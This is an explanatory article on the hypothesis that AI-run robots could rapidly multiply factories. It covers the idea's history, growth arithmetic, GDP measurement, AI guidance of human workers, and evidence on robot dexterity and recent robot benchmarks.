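# The industrial explosion hypothesis: robots that build robot factories

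## What the hypothesis says and where it came from

The industrial explosion hypothesis holds that physical production will grow much faster once machines can do all the work that people now do in it. Robots would staff factories that make more robots, along with the machine tools, chips, power stations and building materials needed for new factories. The new robots would staff those factories, and the cycle would repeat from a larger base. Proponents expect output to double in about a year or less, whereas the world economy now takes decades to double.

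A robot in this sense is any machine that does physical work under automatic control, such as a welding arm, a self-driving excavator or a humanoid (a robot shaped like a person). No single robot would have to build a copy of itself. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make this point in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They describe an array of factories in which machines make parts for other machines, and only the array as a whole reproduces.

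The hypothesis assumes AGI, meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. It differs from the better-known idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI doing AI research. Factories take longer to copy than software. A developer that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies of it, whereas Forethought expects even a perfect humanoid robot design to take years to reach its first few million units.

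### Why factories do not multiply today

Companies already use machine tools to make more machine tools, but a limited supply of workers prevents runaway growth. If a country with a hundred factories and just enough workers to run them builds a hundred more, it can spread the same workers thinly or leave half the factories idle. Either way, output rises by much less than double. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) treats this as the critical limit on physical production, because workers can't be manufactured, however cheap machines become. Damon Binder is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

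The shortage of workers also explains why people add so little new equipment. By Binder's figures, they consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces equipment that has worn out. Saving more would achieve little if the extra machines had no operators, so economies have grown mainly by finding better methods. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the stock of capital (produced things used to produce other things, such as machines and buildings) has grown roughly in line with output since the Industrial Revolution. But capital earns only about a quarter of all income, so its growth explains little of the rise in living standards.

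A robot that can do a worker's job changes this because factories can make more robots. Labour becomes a form of capital, so it is no longer fixed and can grow along with other capital. Factories still can't make ore, land or sunlight, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect scarcity of natural resources to become the limit eventually, but only after many doublings.

### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity growing continuously at a rate g per year doubles in 0.69/g years, where 0.69 is roughly the natural logarithm of 2. At 3% a year, near the recent pace of the world economy, doubling takes 23 years. At 30%, the usual threshold for what this literature calls explosive growth of world output, it takes 2.3 years. A rate of 70% is enough to double the quantity in about one year because, in continuous growth, each addition starts producing at once. Over a decade, an economy becomes 1.35 times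 as large at 3%, 20 times at 30% and about 1,100 times at 70%.

The loop's speed depends on how long capital takes to produce its own equivalent and on reinvestment, the share of output that goes into making more capital instead of to consumers. In a simplified example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories could double in number every two years if they made only more factories. If three-quarters of them do that while the rest make other goods, their number grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

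With fixed technology, that rate stays constant. It would rise if robot production followed a learning curve, in which unit cost falls regularly with each doubling of cumulative production. Solar panels became around 20% cheaper with each doubling of installed capacity, so ten doublings cut the price to about a tenth. If robots followed a similar curve, each generation would take fewer resources to build than the last. In Forethought's simple model, robots that are twice as easy to make multiply twice as fast.

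### A short history of the idea

The mathematician John von Neumann worked on two parts of this idea separately. One was a self-reproducing machine, which he lectured on in 1948 and 1949. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the machine as sitting in a "sea" of spare parts, with a memory tape for instructions. It picks up a part, tests whether it is the right one, throws it back if not, and joins the right ones together until it has built a duplicate. Then it copies its tape into the duplicate and switches it on. Eight kinds of part might be enough, though the machine could need hundreds of thousands or millions of parts in total. Von Neumann never finished the design, and nobody built it.

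This machine differs most from an economy in taking fairly sophisticated components from a sea of parts instead of making them. Von Neumann also put off the question of where its energy would come from. An industrial explosion would have to include the mines, foundries and power stations that he left out. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, he wanted them to carry out arbitrary useful tasks as well as reproduce, an ambition the later writers shared.

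Von Neumann's other contribution was a model of economic growth from the 1930s. It calculates how fast an economy with a fixed list of production methods could expand if it reinvested everything it made. This rate is called the von Neumann growth rate, and Binder's calculation applies it about nine decades later.

The economist Robin Hanson gave the hypothesis something close to its present form in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He writes that factories can double physical capital in weeks or months, while the number of workers grows far more slowly. If factories could also make substitutes for nearly all workers, the economy might double every month or so. Hanson reaches a similar speed by extrapolating from history. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under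 industry, so another jump of comparable size would bring the doubling time down to a month or less. A few past transitions are weak evidence for a forecast, but the argument about workers does not depend on them.

Hanson is sceptical of the intelligence explosion. He argues that people can imagine millions of feedback loops but only about five in history have caused such a jump, so being able to imagine another is weak evidence that it will happen. He makes an exception for labour made in factories because standard growth theory already predicts an explosion from it. He also expects this industrial explosion to come before any intelligence explosion. Forethought expects the reverse because cognitive tasks are easier to automate and have more data available. Events so far fit Forethought's view better. Researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, as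 Binder notes, while factories still need people.

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* imagined a machine that copies people. It argues that for most of history more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Cheap copies of people would restore it, and the economy might then double every year or even every month. The mechanism differs from Hanson's because new ideas drive much of the growth. Part of the support for the argument comes from reading the past as one long acceleration, which Karnofsky acknowledges is disputed.

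The researcher Carl Shulman described the process in terms of factories and robots in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In his account, AI first becomes superintelligent, or far more capable than people, through research on its own software. Car plants then convert to making robots, with AI talking human workers through the unfamiliar steps. Shulman estimated that a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take less than a year to produce an equal set at first, and later only months. When the host objected that a robot's earnings are only a financial return, Shulman agreed that physical copying is a separate matter. A firm can spread the cost of a factory over ten years, but an economy that doubles in one year has to build the whole second factory within that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, also describes converting car factories in an interview with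 Rodriguez, and he too expects a robot economy within months.

The phrase "industrial explosion" was in use by the following year. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a long essay by a former OpenAI researcher, explains in a note that factories cannot build factories now because the labour force is fixed, and that full automation would remove this limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse then defined the term as a rapid and sustained increase in the rate of industrial expansion. Two months later Davidson and Hadshar made it the title of their note, which divides the process into three stages, starting with AI directing human workers. They call the note rough, and its estimates are inconsistent. The main text puts the first robot doubling at around a year, but the final estimate in an appendix is "a few years".

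Binder's 2026 work grew out of a project that Karnofsky started. Binder's technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, assumes no new technology beyond the automation itself and uses official accounts of what every American industry buys from every other industry. Under these assumptions, a fully automated economy doubles in about a year. Binder concludes that economists who expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. He allows that they may be right, but says that this is a claim about technology, not economics.

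### How the versions differ

| Version | Superintelligence needed? | Technology held fixed? | What it measures | Headline doubling time or growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, Overcoming Bias | No | Not stated; growth comes from capital | The whole economy | A month or so |
| Karnofsky | No | No; ideas drive growth | Total economic output | A year or a month |
| Shulman, Dwarkesh Podcast | Comes first | No, but stays close to known robotics | Robots with their factories and computers | Under a year, then months |
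| Aschenbrenner | Comes first | No | Economic growth | 30% a year and beyond |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Not for the loop, but fast AI-driven research comes first | No | Physical output | A few years or even months; days or weeks at peak |
| Davidson and Hadshar, Forethought | Not for the loop, but an intelligence explosion starts first | For the initial estimate only | Number of robots | About a year; eventually days or weeks |
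| Binder | No | Yes | Physical output | About a year |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from people answering different questions. Days or weeks is a guess at the doubling time late in the process, after long improvement. For the first doublings, with roughly present technology, Shulman, Forethought and Binder all estimate about a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be, because they had some contact over the work. Forethought credits Binder with suggesting one of the two methods in its note, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments.

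### Physical output and GDP

GDP, the usual measure of an economy's size, adds up goods and services at their prices. This works tolerably well while relative prices change slowly. In an industrial explosion, the price of manufactured goods would collapse relative to the price of anything that still requires human labor, and the GDP figure would come to depend largely on which prices were used to calculate it.

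Suppose an economy makes 100 machines and 100 haircuts, each worth a dollar. Automation then raises the number of machines sixteenfold, to 1,600, and their price falls to a sixteenth of a dollar, while haircuts stay as they were. How much the economy has grown depends on which prices are used to value the same output. It has grown 8.5-fold at the old prices, but only 1.9-fold at the new ones. American statisticians update the prices as they go, which would give a figure of fourfold.

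Economists call the underlying effect Baumol's cost disease: sectors whose productivity rises slowly take up a growing share of spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite American farming, which employed a large part of the workforce in 1900 but became so productive that it now makes up less than one percent of GDP. They add that entirely new products make the accounting even more ambiguous because they have no earlier price to compare with. Aschenbrenner concedes that rules requiring human doctors and lawyers, or a preference for human nannies, could hold down the GDP figures while factories multiplied.

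Binder therefore does not try to convert his result into GDP. He argues that military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever its dollar price. This is reasonable, but his source tables record dollars, so "physical output" still means a bundle of very different goods weighted by 2017 prices, and a doubling of it may consist mostly of machinery that no household wants. Because he measures industrial output rather than GDP, a forecast that industry will double every year can be compatible with a forecast of modest GDP growth.

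### The links in the loop

A sceptical piece on Aschenbrenner in the magazine Nautilus raises the question of what the robots would build their factories with, and suggests the reply would be resources that more robots have mined and transported. That is indeed the reply, so "automated" has to cover mining and transport as well as the factories. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* discusses the idea. Reaching self-sufficiency, and then growing at the speeds in the table, requires several conditions to hold. They are not independent, since an AI good enough to meet the first would help meet most of the others.

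1. AI has to control robot bodies well enough to replace human hands in factories, in mines and on building sites.
2. Industry has to make robots by the million, cheaply enough that replacing a worker pays.
3. The supply chain behind the robots has to run with few or no people. The measure here is closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and control that a self-reproducing system makes without outside help.
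4. Tasks that still need people must not hold back all the rest.
5. The full set of machines and buildings has to be able to produce its own equivalent in a year or two, not in ten.
6. Today's economy, which mostly serves consumers and owns few robots, has to convert itself into one that can do this.
7. Whoever owns the output has to put much of it back into more capacity.
8. For growth to speed up beyond the first yearly doublings, the robots and factories themselves have to improve. Binder's version does without this link; the forecasts of days or weeks depend on it.

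## The three-stage model and its first stage, AI directing human workers

In the first stage of Forethought's three-stage model, AI raises physical output by telling human workers what to do. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to come first because factories already have workers but few robots that can replace them. The second stage is autonomous robot factories, and the third is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building.

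| Stage | Who directs the work | Who does the physical work | What moves the economy on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | People | People and specialised robots | AI overtakes people at cognitive work |
| AI-directed human labour | AI | Mostly people | People can only work so fast, so demand for robots rises |
| Fully autonomous robot factories | AI | Robots | Large machines reach a limit on building speed, and smaller ones build faster |
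| Nanotechnology | AI | Very small machines | |

Davidson and MacAskill keep the same order in Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, but call the second stage "autonomous replicators".

The stages overlap because robots improve gradually. People would keep the tasks where their advantage over robots is largest and give these up one by one. The first capable robots would probably specialise in making more robots, which Forethought expects to be especially valuable work. In the discussion under the note, one of its authors granted some chance that AI skips the robot stage and goes straight to nanotechnology or small-scale biotechnology.

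Another commenter on Forethought's note doubted that AI would need to direct people where machines already exist. Tesla, for example, has plenty of cars on the road that lack only the software to drive themselves. This seems right for vehicles and other machines that already have motors and sensors, but not for the large amount of work that people do with their hands.

### How AI would direct people

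The first stage requires no progress in robotics, so it could start as soon as AI is good enough at cognitive work. Forethought assumes AI that matches top human experts but does not surpass them.

Workers would carry phones or wear other devices with cameras and microphones. AI would watch each person's work and give specific advice as they did it. Someone repairing an unfamiliar pump, for example, could hear which bolt to loosen next and learn of a mistake before closing the casing.

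The same recordings would show where a whole factory loses time. AI could then change the order of the steps or the way parts reach the line, and check whether output rose. On a large building project, it could follow every crew and revise the plan when a delivery was late. Human managers already do this, but they see much less of the work.

Forethought expects many office workers to take manual jobs once AI does their cognitive work, adding to the manual workforce. Binder also thinks people might crowd into factories during the investment boom that follows AGI. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, so owners would bring idle plants back into use.

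### Testing the tenfold estimate

Forethought estimates that AI-directed human labor could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. The estimate multiplies a factor of 2 for more productive workers, 3 for better-run firms and 2 for a larger manual workforce, for an exact product of 12. Forethought says it is uncertain about the size of each gain.

The factor for workers rests on two comparisons. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies within firms find that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The wage range is weak support because pay also varies with location and danger, and if a typical labourer earns the middle of the range, the best paid earn only a third more. The studies of output are more direct. But to reach a factor of 2, advice would have to make the average worker as productive as the very best, and although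 AI can pass on knowledge and catch mistakes, it can't give workers stamina or a welder's manual skill.

In an exchange quoted under Forethought's note, David Manheim says he thinks the estimate may be too low because it assumes a normal distribution of productivity, in which nobody is far above average. If a few workers are many times better than the rest, bringing others up to their level would achieve much more. Benjamin Todd replied that studies usually find a normal distribution of output, and that extreme differences show up clearly only in elite knowledge work. Manheim notes that many performance measures can't capture extreme results. For factory work, Todd's answer is still more convincing, because a machine or conveyor often sets the pace.

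The factor of 3 for firms, which comes from comparing top firms with the average, has the weakest support. By Binder's reading of US plant data, the plant at the 90th percentile of a typical manufacturing industry makes only about 50% more per unit of input than the average plant. If productivity follows the lognormal distribution that Binder assumes, about one plant in 8,000 would be three times as productive as the average.

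AI probably couldn't fully close even this smaller gap. Binder attributes about a third of the spread between plants to things AGI could plausibly supply: management, research, information technology and the benefits of workers' education. The rest reflects pricing, location and errors in the data. A plant that can charge more for the same product looks more productive in these figures, but a better manager elsewhere can't copy its advantage. Closing a third of the gap would raise output by roughly 15%. Some of that gain would have to wait for new equipment, because Binder assumes AI also rebuilds plants to the best existing standard.

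Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions. A firm can make three times as much per worker simply because it owns more machines, whereas Binder's measure also counts machines and materials as inputs. Binder's measure suits this stage better because directing workers doesn't add machines.

Multiplying the first two factors also counts some gains twice. Well-run plants do better partly because they have better workers, so a leading firm's advantage already includes some of the gain from improving its staff. When Forethought estimates how fast factories could copy themselves, it uses a factor of only 2 to 4 for AI management instead of the combined factor of 6, because new factories are hard to build quickly.

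The last factor requires the manual workforce to double. A commenter on Forethought's note points out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide. High wages could draw subsistence farmers into factories if tractors took over their farm work, but the commenter expects many office workers to prefer unemployment benefits or a basic income to manual work.

Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* uses a language model to classify the tasks in American occupations and finds that people could do about 34% of them remotely. If those tasks take up a third of working time and everyone who does them moved to on-site work, on-site labour would grow by about half, or by about a quarter if only half of them moved, as Epoch AI assumes. The move would also take time. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models displaced cognitive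 workers as having to search for jobs in other occupations, and some of them become unemployed.

On-site work includes nursing, teaching and shop work, so these figures don't translate directly into factory staff. Factories in rich countries employ a small share of all workers, so they could double their staff without such a large movement of people, but they would then run short of machines.

Steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night, so extra workers would add little there. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's technical account, gives a rough estimate of spare machine time across industry by comparing American plants at their present hours with the same plants staffed around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation. With free labour, the fastest possible growth rate rises from 61% to 85% a year, or by about two-fifths. Output would rise by a smaller proportion, because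 growth is what remains after replacing worn-out equipment, and equipment wears out at the same yearly rate in both cases. Extra labour on existing machines could therefore raise output by perhaps a third. It could raise output more in building and repair work done with hand tools.

The total falls quickly as these lower figures replace the original ones.

| Assumptions | Workers | Firms | More manual workers | Total gain |
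|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's estimate | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12, given as about 10 |
| Average plants reach the 90th percentile | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Plants close a third of that gap | 2 | 1.15 | 2 | 4.6 |
| As above, with the low figure for workers and half of US remote workers moving | 1.5 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 2.2 |

A two- to fivefold gain looks more likely for the United States than a tenfold one. The gain could be larger if AI found methods that no plant uses today, which is one of Forethought's reasons for rounding up. Poorer countries also have more room to improve, although much of their disadvantage comes from a lack of machines, roads and reliable power.

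Epoch AI uses a different method and reaches a similar range for GDP. In its scenarios, automating remote work multiplies the American economy by about two at the low end and by more than ten at the high end. The gap between the two comes from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. The low scenario sets it at 0.5, which makes on-site work hard to replace. Unlimited remote work could then multiply output by only about 1.5, and the extra on-site workers bring this to 1.9.

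The high scenario sets the elasticity at 10, so cheap remote work can replace most on-site work. Epoch AI considers this more likely, partly because American GDP fell only about 9% when roughly a third of workers went remote in 2020. But those workers were mostly doing their old tasks from home, which is little evidence that more desk work can replace bricklaying. The low scenario is therefore the better guide to physical output.

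### What trials of AI guidance have found

Direct evidence on manual workers is scarce. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, gives only desk workers as examples of the people in randomised trials: consultants, web developers and customer service agents.

These trials give some support to the idea that AI can lift weaker workers towards the level of stronger ones. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 solved a business problem either with or without an AI assistant. The assistant narrowed the gap between people with more and less education but did not close it, because the more educated participants used the tool somewhat better. Everyone then did a further exercise without AI, and the underlying differences still affected performance. If manual work is similar, workers would keep the gain only while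 they had AI guidance.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. AI improved how agents dealt with customers, but not how well they resolved the customers' problems. Something similar could happen in a factory if AI sped up individual tasks but a shortage of parts still delayed the finished product.

Companies have already tried guiding technicians with augmented reality, which overlays instructions on what the worker sees. Alagusundaram (2026), in *Why Industrial Augmented Reality Pilots Failed To Scale*, argues that success depends less on the headset than on whether the system behind it can recognise the equipment, use its live data and work across a whole fleet of machines. Better AI should help with recognition, but someone still has to connect the system to the equipment's data.

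Newer products are meant to reduce the work of writing instructions. *Turning Company Manuals into AI Work Instructions* (Williams, 2026) describes a preview of Spark, a tool from Campfire that converts manuals and design files into guidance for workers. Experts are still responsible for checking this guidance. If AI becomes as reliable as the best human experts, as Forethought assumes, this checking should matter less, but estimates of how much more a manual worker would then produce are still guesses.

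### Why the gain does not repeat

Even a tenfold gain would not amount to an industrial explosion, because AI can bring every worker and plant up to the best standard only once. A tenfold gain is a little over three doublings, and a 2.2-fold gain is just over one. After that, growth would continue only as fast as AI found better methods or industry replaced people with robots.

The extra output could pay for more machines, but there would still be too few workers to run them. A full-time employee works around 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so staffing one post day and night takes more than four people, however good the instructions are. People also tire, and they need time to learn unfamiliar movements even when AI explains each one.

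Workers would also have to accept the arrangement. The AI needs constant recording to give specific advice, and workers could easily object to that. The XR Beat, the trade publication that carried Williams's article, has reported on privacy concerns over Amazon's delivery glasses and the company's response. Governments could restrict such monitoring, and existing limits on working hours would still apply. Forethought says that AI could in principle direct workers quite soon, but that the pace depends on regulation and on how well people adapt.

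The first stage can still help robots start building more robots sooner, if workers use their higher productivity to build robots and convert factories. If productivity doubled instead of rising tenfold, workers would have less spare capacity for this, so the first large robot fleet would probably take longer to build. The smaller gain would not slow the loop once robots could run it.

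## Whether AI that can reason can also do manual work

Growth could repeat only once robots took over the physical work that people directed by AI would otherwise still do. Binder expects this to follow closely from AGI because he thinks AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot. Remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning on the job, so AI that could do them would lack only the motors and grippers for manual work.

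AI that could do every remote job could, by definition, operate machines from a distance, since some people do that for a living. But AI could be better than people at mathematics, programming and office work for years before it could fit the wiring in a car door, and factories would still need people during those years.

### The case that robots mainly lack control

Binder's evidence is mostly historical. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Others have built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles, and surgeons have operated through robots. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see, so engineers had to program every motion in advance at great cost. Binder adds that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers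 worked by a cable and no sense of touch.

The prostheses are weaker evidence than they seem, because the wearer still feels the cable pulling on the shoulder and often has a healthy second hand. They do show that a capable brain can do a lot of manual work even when the hand it controls is poor.

Cotra takes a similar view in her debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk. She thinks poor brains, more than poor bodies, keep humanoids from doing much useful work today, and that self-driving cars had the same problem. The comparison is limited, because a car has only a few controls and driving requires avoiding contact with other objects, while manual work consists largely of handling them.

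Models built for reasoning can already control robots to some extent. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that one of its models could do so by writing code or, where code was not enough, by following the pattern of a handful of human demonstrations. Binder notes that language models now run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, but that they mainly supply high-level control, while the fine movements come from training on recordings of people steering machines. He gives no success rates for either kind of control.

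### Why reasoning might not bring dexterity

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The usual explanation of Moravec's paradox is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, but very little time for abstract thought. People therefore don't notice how much computation goes into picking up a cup. Lee similarly says that dancing is fairly easy for robots, while picking up something fragile is harder because it requires exactly the right force.

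People judge how much force to apply to an object largely by touch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), argues that companies cannot teach robots human dexterity by showing them video of people's hands, because video does not record touch or force. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and others to the stretching of skin. Muscles and tendons also sense force.

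Brooks illustrates the point with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic, but she can still see and still has feeling in the rest of her hand. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long to light one.

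More video might not make up for the lack of touch data. Machine learning transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language processing, but Brooks points out that each time developers started with signals that people already knew how to store and send. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice compression must preserve for a listener to understand it, and people already used cameras to record images and writing to record language. Nobody has developed an equivalent for touch, so there is no large archive of touch data to train on, and researchers still have to find out what such an archive should contain.

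One reader objected that the woman with numb fingers had learned to light matches by feel, whereas a machine could learn to rely on other signals from the start. Another reader pointed to Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that Stenger works as a law clerk and her dexterity is far below what a factory job demands. Without touch, nobody can reach into a pocket they can't see into and pull out the right object. A robot might manage this with a camera in its fingers, and Brooks expects future robots to have eyes in their hands.

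Brooks and Binder disagree less than they seem to. Brooks told a reader that his argument is against relying on ordinary cameras alone, as Tesla and the robot company Figure planned to do, not against using other sensors. Binder is discussing future AI with whatever sensors it needs. They leave open how quickly such AI could solve the problem of touch. It could perhaps design a new sensor in an afternoon, but someone would still have to build it, use it until it wore out, and then build a better one.

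### How robots learn to move

Most new robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, which can already recognise, for example, a mug and its handle, and then train it on recordings of people controlling robots.

Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, describes two ways to make these recordings. An operator either moves one robot by hand while an identical robot copies it, or steers a robot with a headset and hand controllers. The operator repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the movements. This works well for a towel, which can bunch up in more ways than a programmer could list.

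Imitation alone tends to limit the robot to what its operator could do. Reinforcement learning can take it beyond that. The robot attempts the task itself, a person or another model scores the result, and training makes the movements that led to success more likely. This is slow on real robots because each attempt takes time and someone may have to put the objects back. Simulators allow many more attempts but reproduce physical contact imperfectly. Scientific American describes most humanoids as still learning with teleoperators or in simulators.

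*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. A reasoning model watches the scene, plans the steps and checks whether each one has worked. A vision-language-action model moves the body. This partly answers another of Brooks's criticisms, that robots learn to map each sensation directly to an action, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. But Google's system plans steps such as walking to a shelf, and Brooks also means much finer steps, such as getting a match the right way round between two fingers.

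Training data for robots remains scarce. Language models learned from an internet's worth of text, but no comparable stock of robot movements exists. Cotra expects more capable AI to learn from fewer examples, which would reduce the need for data. Parada says that Google's smaller model can already adapt to a new two-armed robot with typically fewer than 200 examples. If each lasted 30 seconds, that would be under two hours of movement. However, this transfers existing skills to a new body, which is easier than learning a new trade.

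Robots at work would also produce data, so the shortage should ease as their numbers grow. But they first have to be useful enough for someone to buy them.

### What recent robots can do

Results in Google's own tests vary widely. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the figures for the model released in July 2026. Parada announced its successor in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), and a Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives some of the successor's figures.

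| Model | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Humanoid picks up objects from a shelf | 76% |
| | The same, from a table | 68% |
| | The same, from the floor | 46% |
| | Five-fingered hand unscrews a light bulb | 92% |
| | Five-fingered hand screws one in | 36% |
| | Five-fingered hand ties a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Two-fingered grippers pick and place objects | 74% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Closes the lid of a toolbox | 93%, up from 0% |
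| | Takes down a hanging mug and puts it on a table | 75%, up from 29% |
| | Sweeps rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 52%, up from 0% |
| | Humanoid sorts metal brackets at Mercedes-Benz | 96% |

To screw in a light bulb, a robot has to line up the threads, which people do largely by feel, whereas a bulb already in its socket only has to be turned. The gap between 92% and 36% is what we would expect if Brooks is right, although one pair of tasks is weak evidence. Progress between the two models is harder to judge because the robots and set-ups may differ. Gemini Robotics 2 completed a dustpan task 32% of the time with a five-fingered hand, while the earlier model scored 0% at sweeping into a dustpan in the November comparison.

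The Mercedes-Benz trial matters most for industry because it took place on working production lines, in Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid took brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each into its place in a container. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved the model, and that performance fell only slightly on the real line. A few weeks is long for such a simple job, but every other robot doing the same job could then use the trained model.

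Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026). Without these details, readers cannot tell how precise the 96% success rate is or whether the robot kept up with a person. If the rate is per bracket and the robot handled one bracket a minute, it would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift.

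A robot that detected its failures could try again. Two attempts at 96% would succeed 99.8% of the time and three attempts 99.99%, if each attempt had the same chance of success. Retries will often have a lower chance, because a bracket tangled with its neighbours is likely to cause another failure. Google's figure may also already include retries. Lee is wary of extrapolating. He recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Going from 96% to 99.99% means cutting failures by a factor of 400. This is easier in factories than on public roads, because factories can keep people out of the way and put the parts in the same place every time.

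### What teleoperation can show

Teleoperation can show whether a robot is limited by its AI or its hardware. If a person can do a task by controlling the robot remotely, the hardware is good enough and better AI could do the task too. If the person can't, the hardware may be the problem.

By this test, Binder is right about a good deal of work, including handling radioactive material and some surgery. His cases show that the work is possible, but he gives no speeds or error rates. The machines were also built for one purpose and used where a person could not go, so a high price was acceptable. The success of a surgical robot does not guarantee that a cheap general-purpose arm could assemble a gearbox.

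People do much worse when operating the robots that companies use to collect training data. Holson says that operators get no standard force feedback from the robot's wrists and no sense of touch, and can do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them. Judging from videos, he estimates that the robots are precise to about one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold a T-shirt but not to put a screw into a hole.

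But while an operator's success is good evidence that a robot's hardware is adequate, a failure is only weak evidence that it isn't, because the link between person and robot may be at fault. The five-fingered hand in Google's tests can move in 22 independent ways, which is a lot for somebody holding a controller. AI, by contrast, can read every sensor directly and drive each joint separately.

Researchers are trying to improve the link between the operator and the robot. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which the operator wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away. The robot hand follows the operator's fingers and has touch sensors, and the operator feels the forces on its joints. This allows the device to record touch as well as movement. Brooks considers it a step forward but still far short of capturing everything a person senses.

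A robot that does a task slowly is less of a problem than one that can't do it. A robot that took four times as long over each task, about the same slowdown as the woman with numb fingertips, could still match one full-time worker by running day and night. It would be too slow for a busy assembly line, but several robots could share the work if they were cheap. When a reader made a similar point to Brooks, he replied that speed was irrelevant to his argument, which is that current methods will not teach robots the tasks at all.

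### Whether robots need human-like hands

Much of Brooks's case depends on the humanoid companies' promise that their robots will do existing jobs without any change to the work. A robot has to match human hands to do that. If factories can change the work to suit the robot, its hands can be much less capable.

Robots have picked up objects with simple grippers for decades. The most common robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, and Brooks notes that the German company Schunk sells over 1,000 varieties. Suction cups are also common. Packaging firms developed soft materials for parcels alongside the suction cups that lift them, so suction is now the fastest way for robots to grab such parcels. According to Brooks, no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

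Binder expects AI to take this further. Factory work requires dexterity because engineers designed the processes around people, but a robot doesn't need to hold a drill and squeeze its trigger if the drill is part of its arm. Lee is sceptical about timing but grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the machines, for example with bigger knobs.

The engineer Eric Drexler goes further in AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, arguing that humanoids are too costly, clumsy and slow for advanced manufacturing. Most motions in a factory already come from simple, single-purpose machines. In Drexler's example, a product takes 1,000 motions to make, and a general-purpose robot takes one second per motion. A thousand robots working side by side would finish one product per second on average. A chain of 1,000 single-motion devices, each ten times as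 fast as a robot and a hundredth of the price, would finish ten products per second and cost as much as ten robots. For the same money, the chain would make 1,000 times as many products as the robots.

The ratios are Drexler's assumptions, and the advantage disappears if the factory makes only a few of each product, because most of the chain would stand idle. Designing 1,000 special devices is also expensive. Drexler answers that AI will design them, and that computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers will make the parts. The bottleneck would then be design, which is cognitive work, and dexterity would matter much less than in Binder's or Brooks's account.

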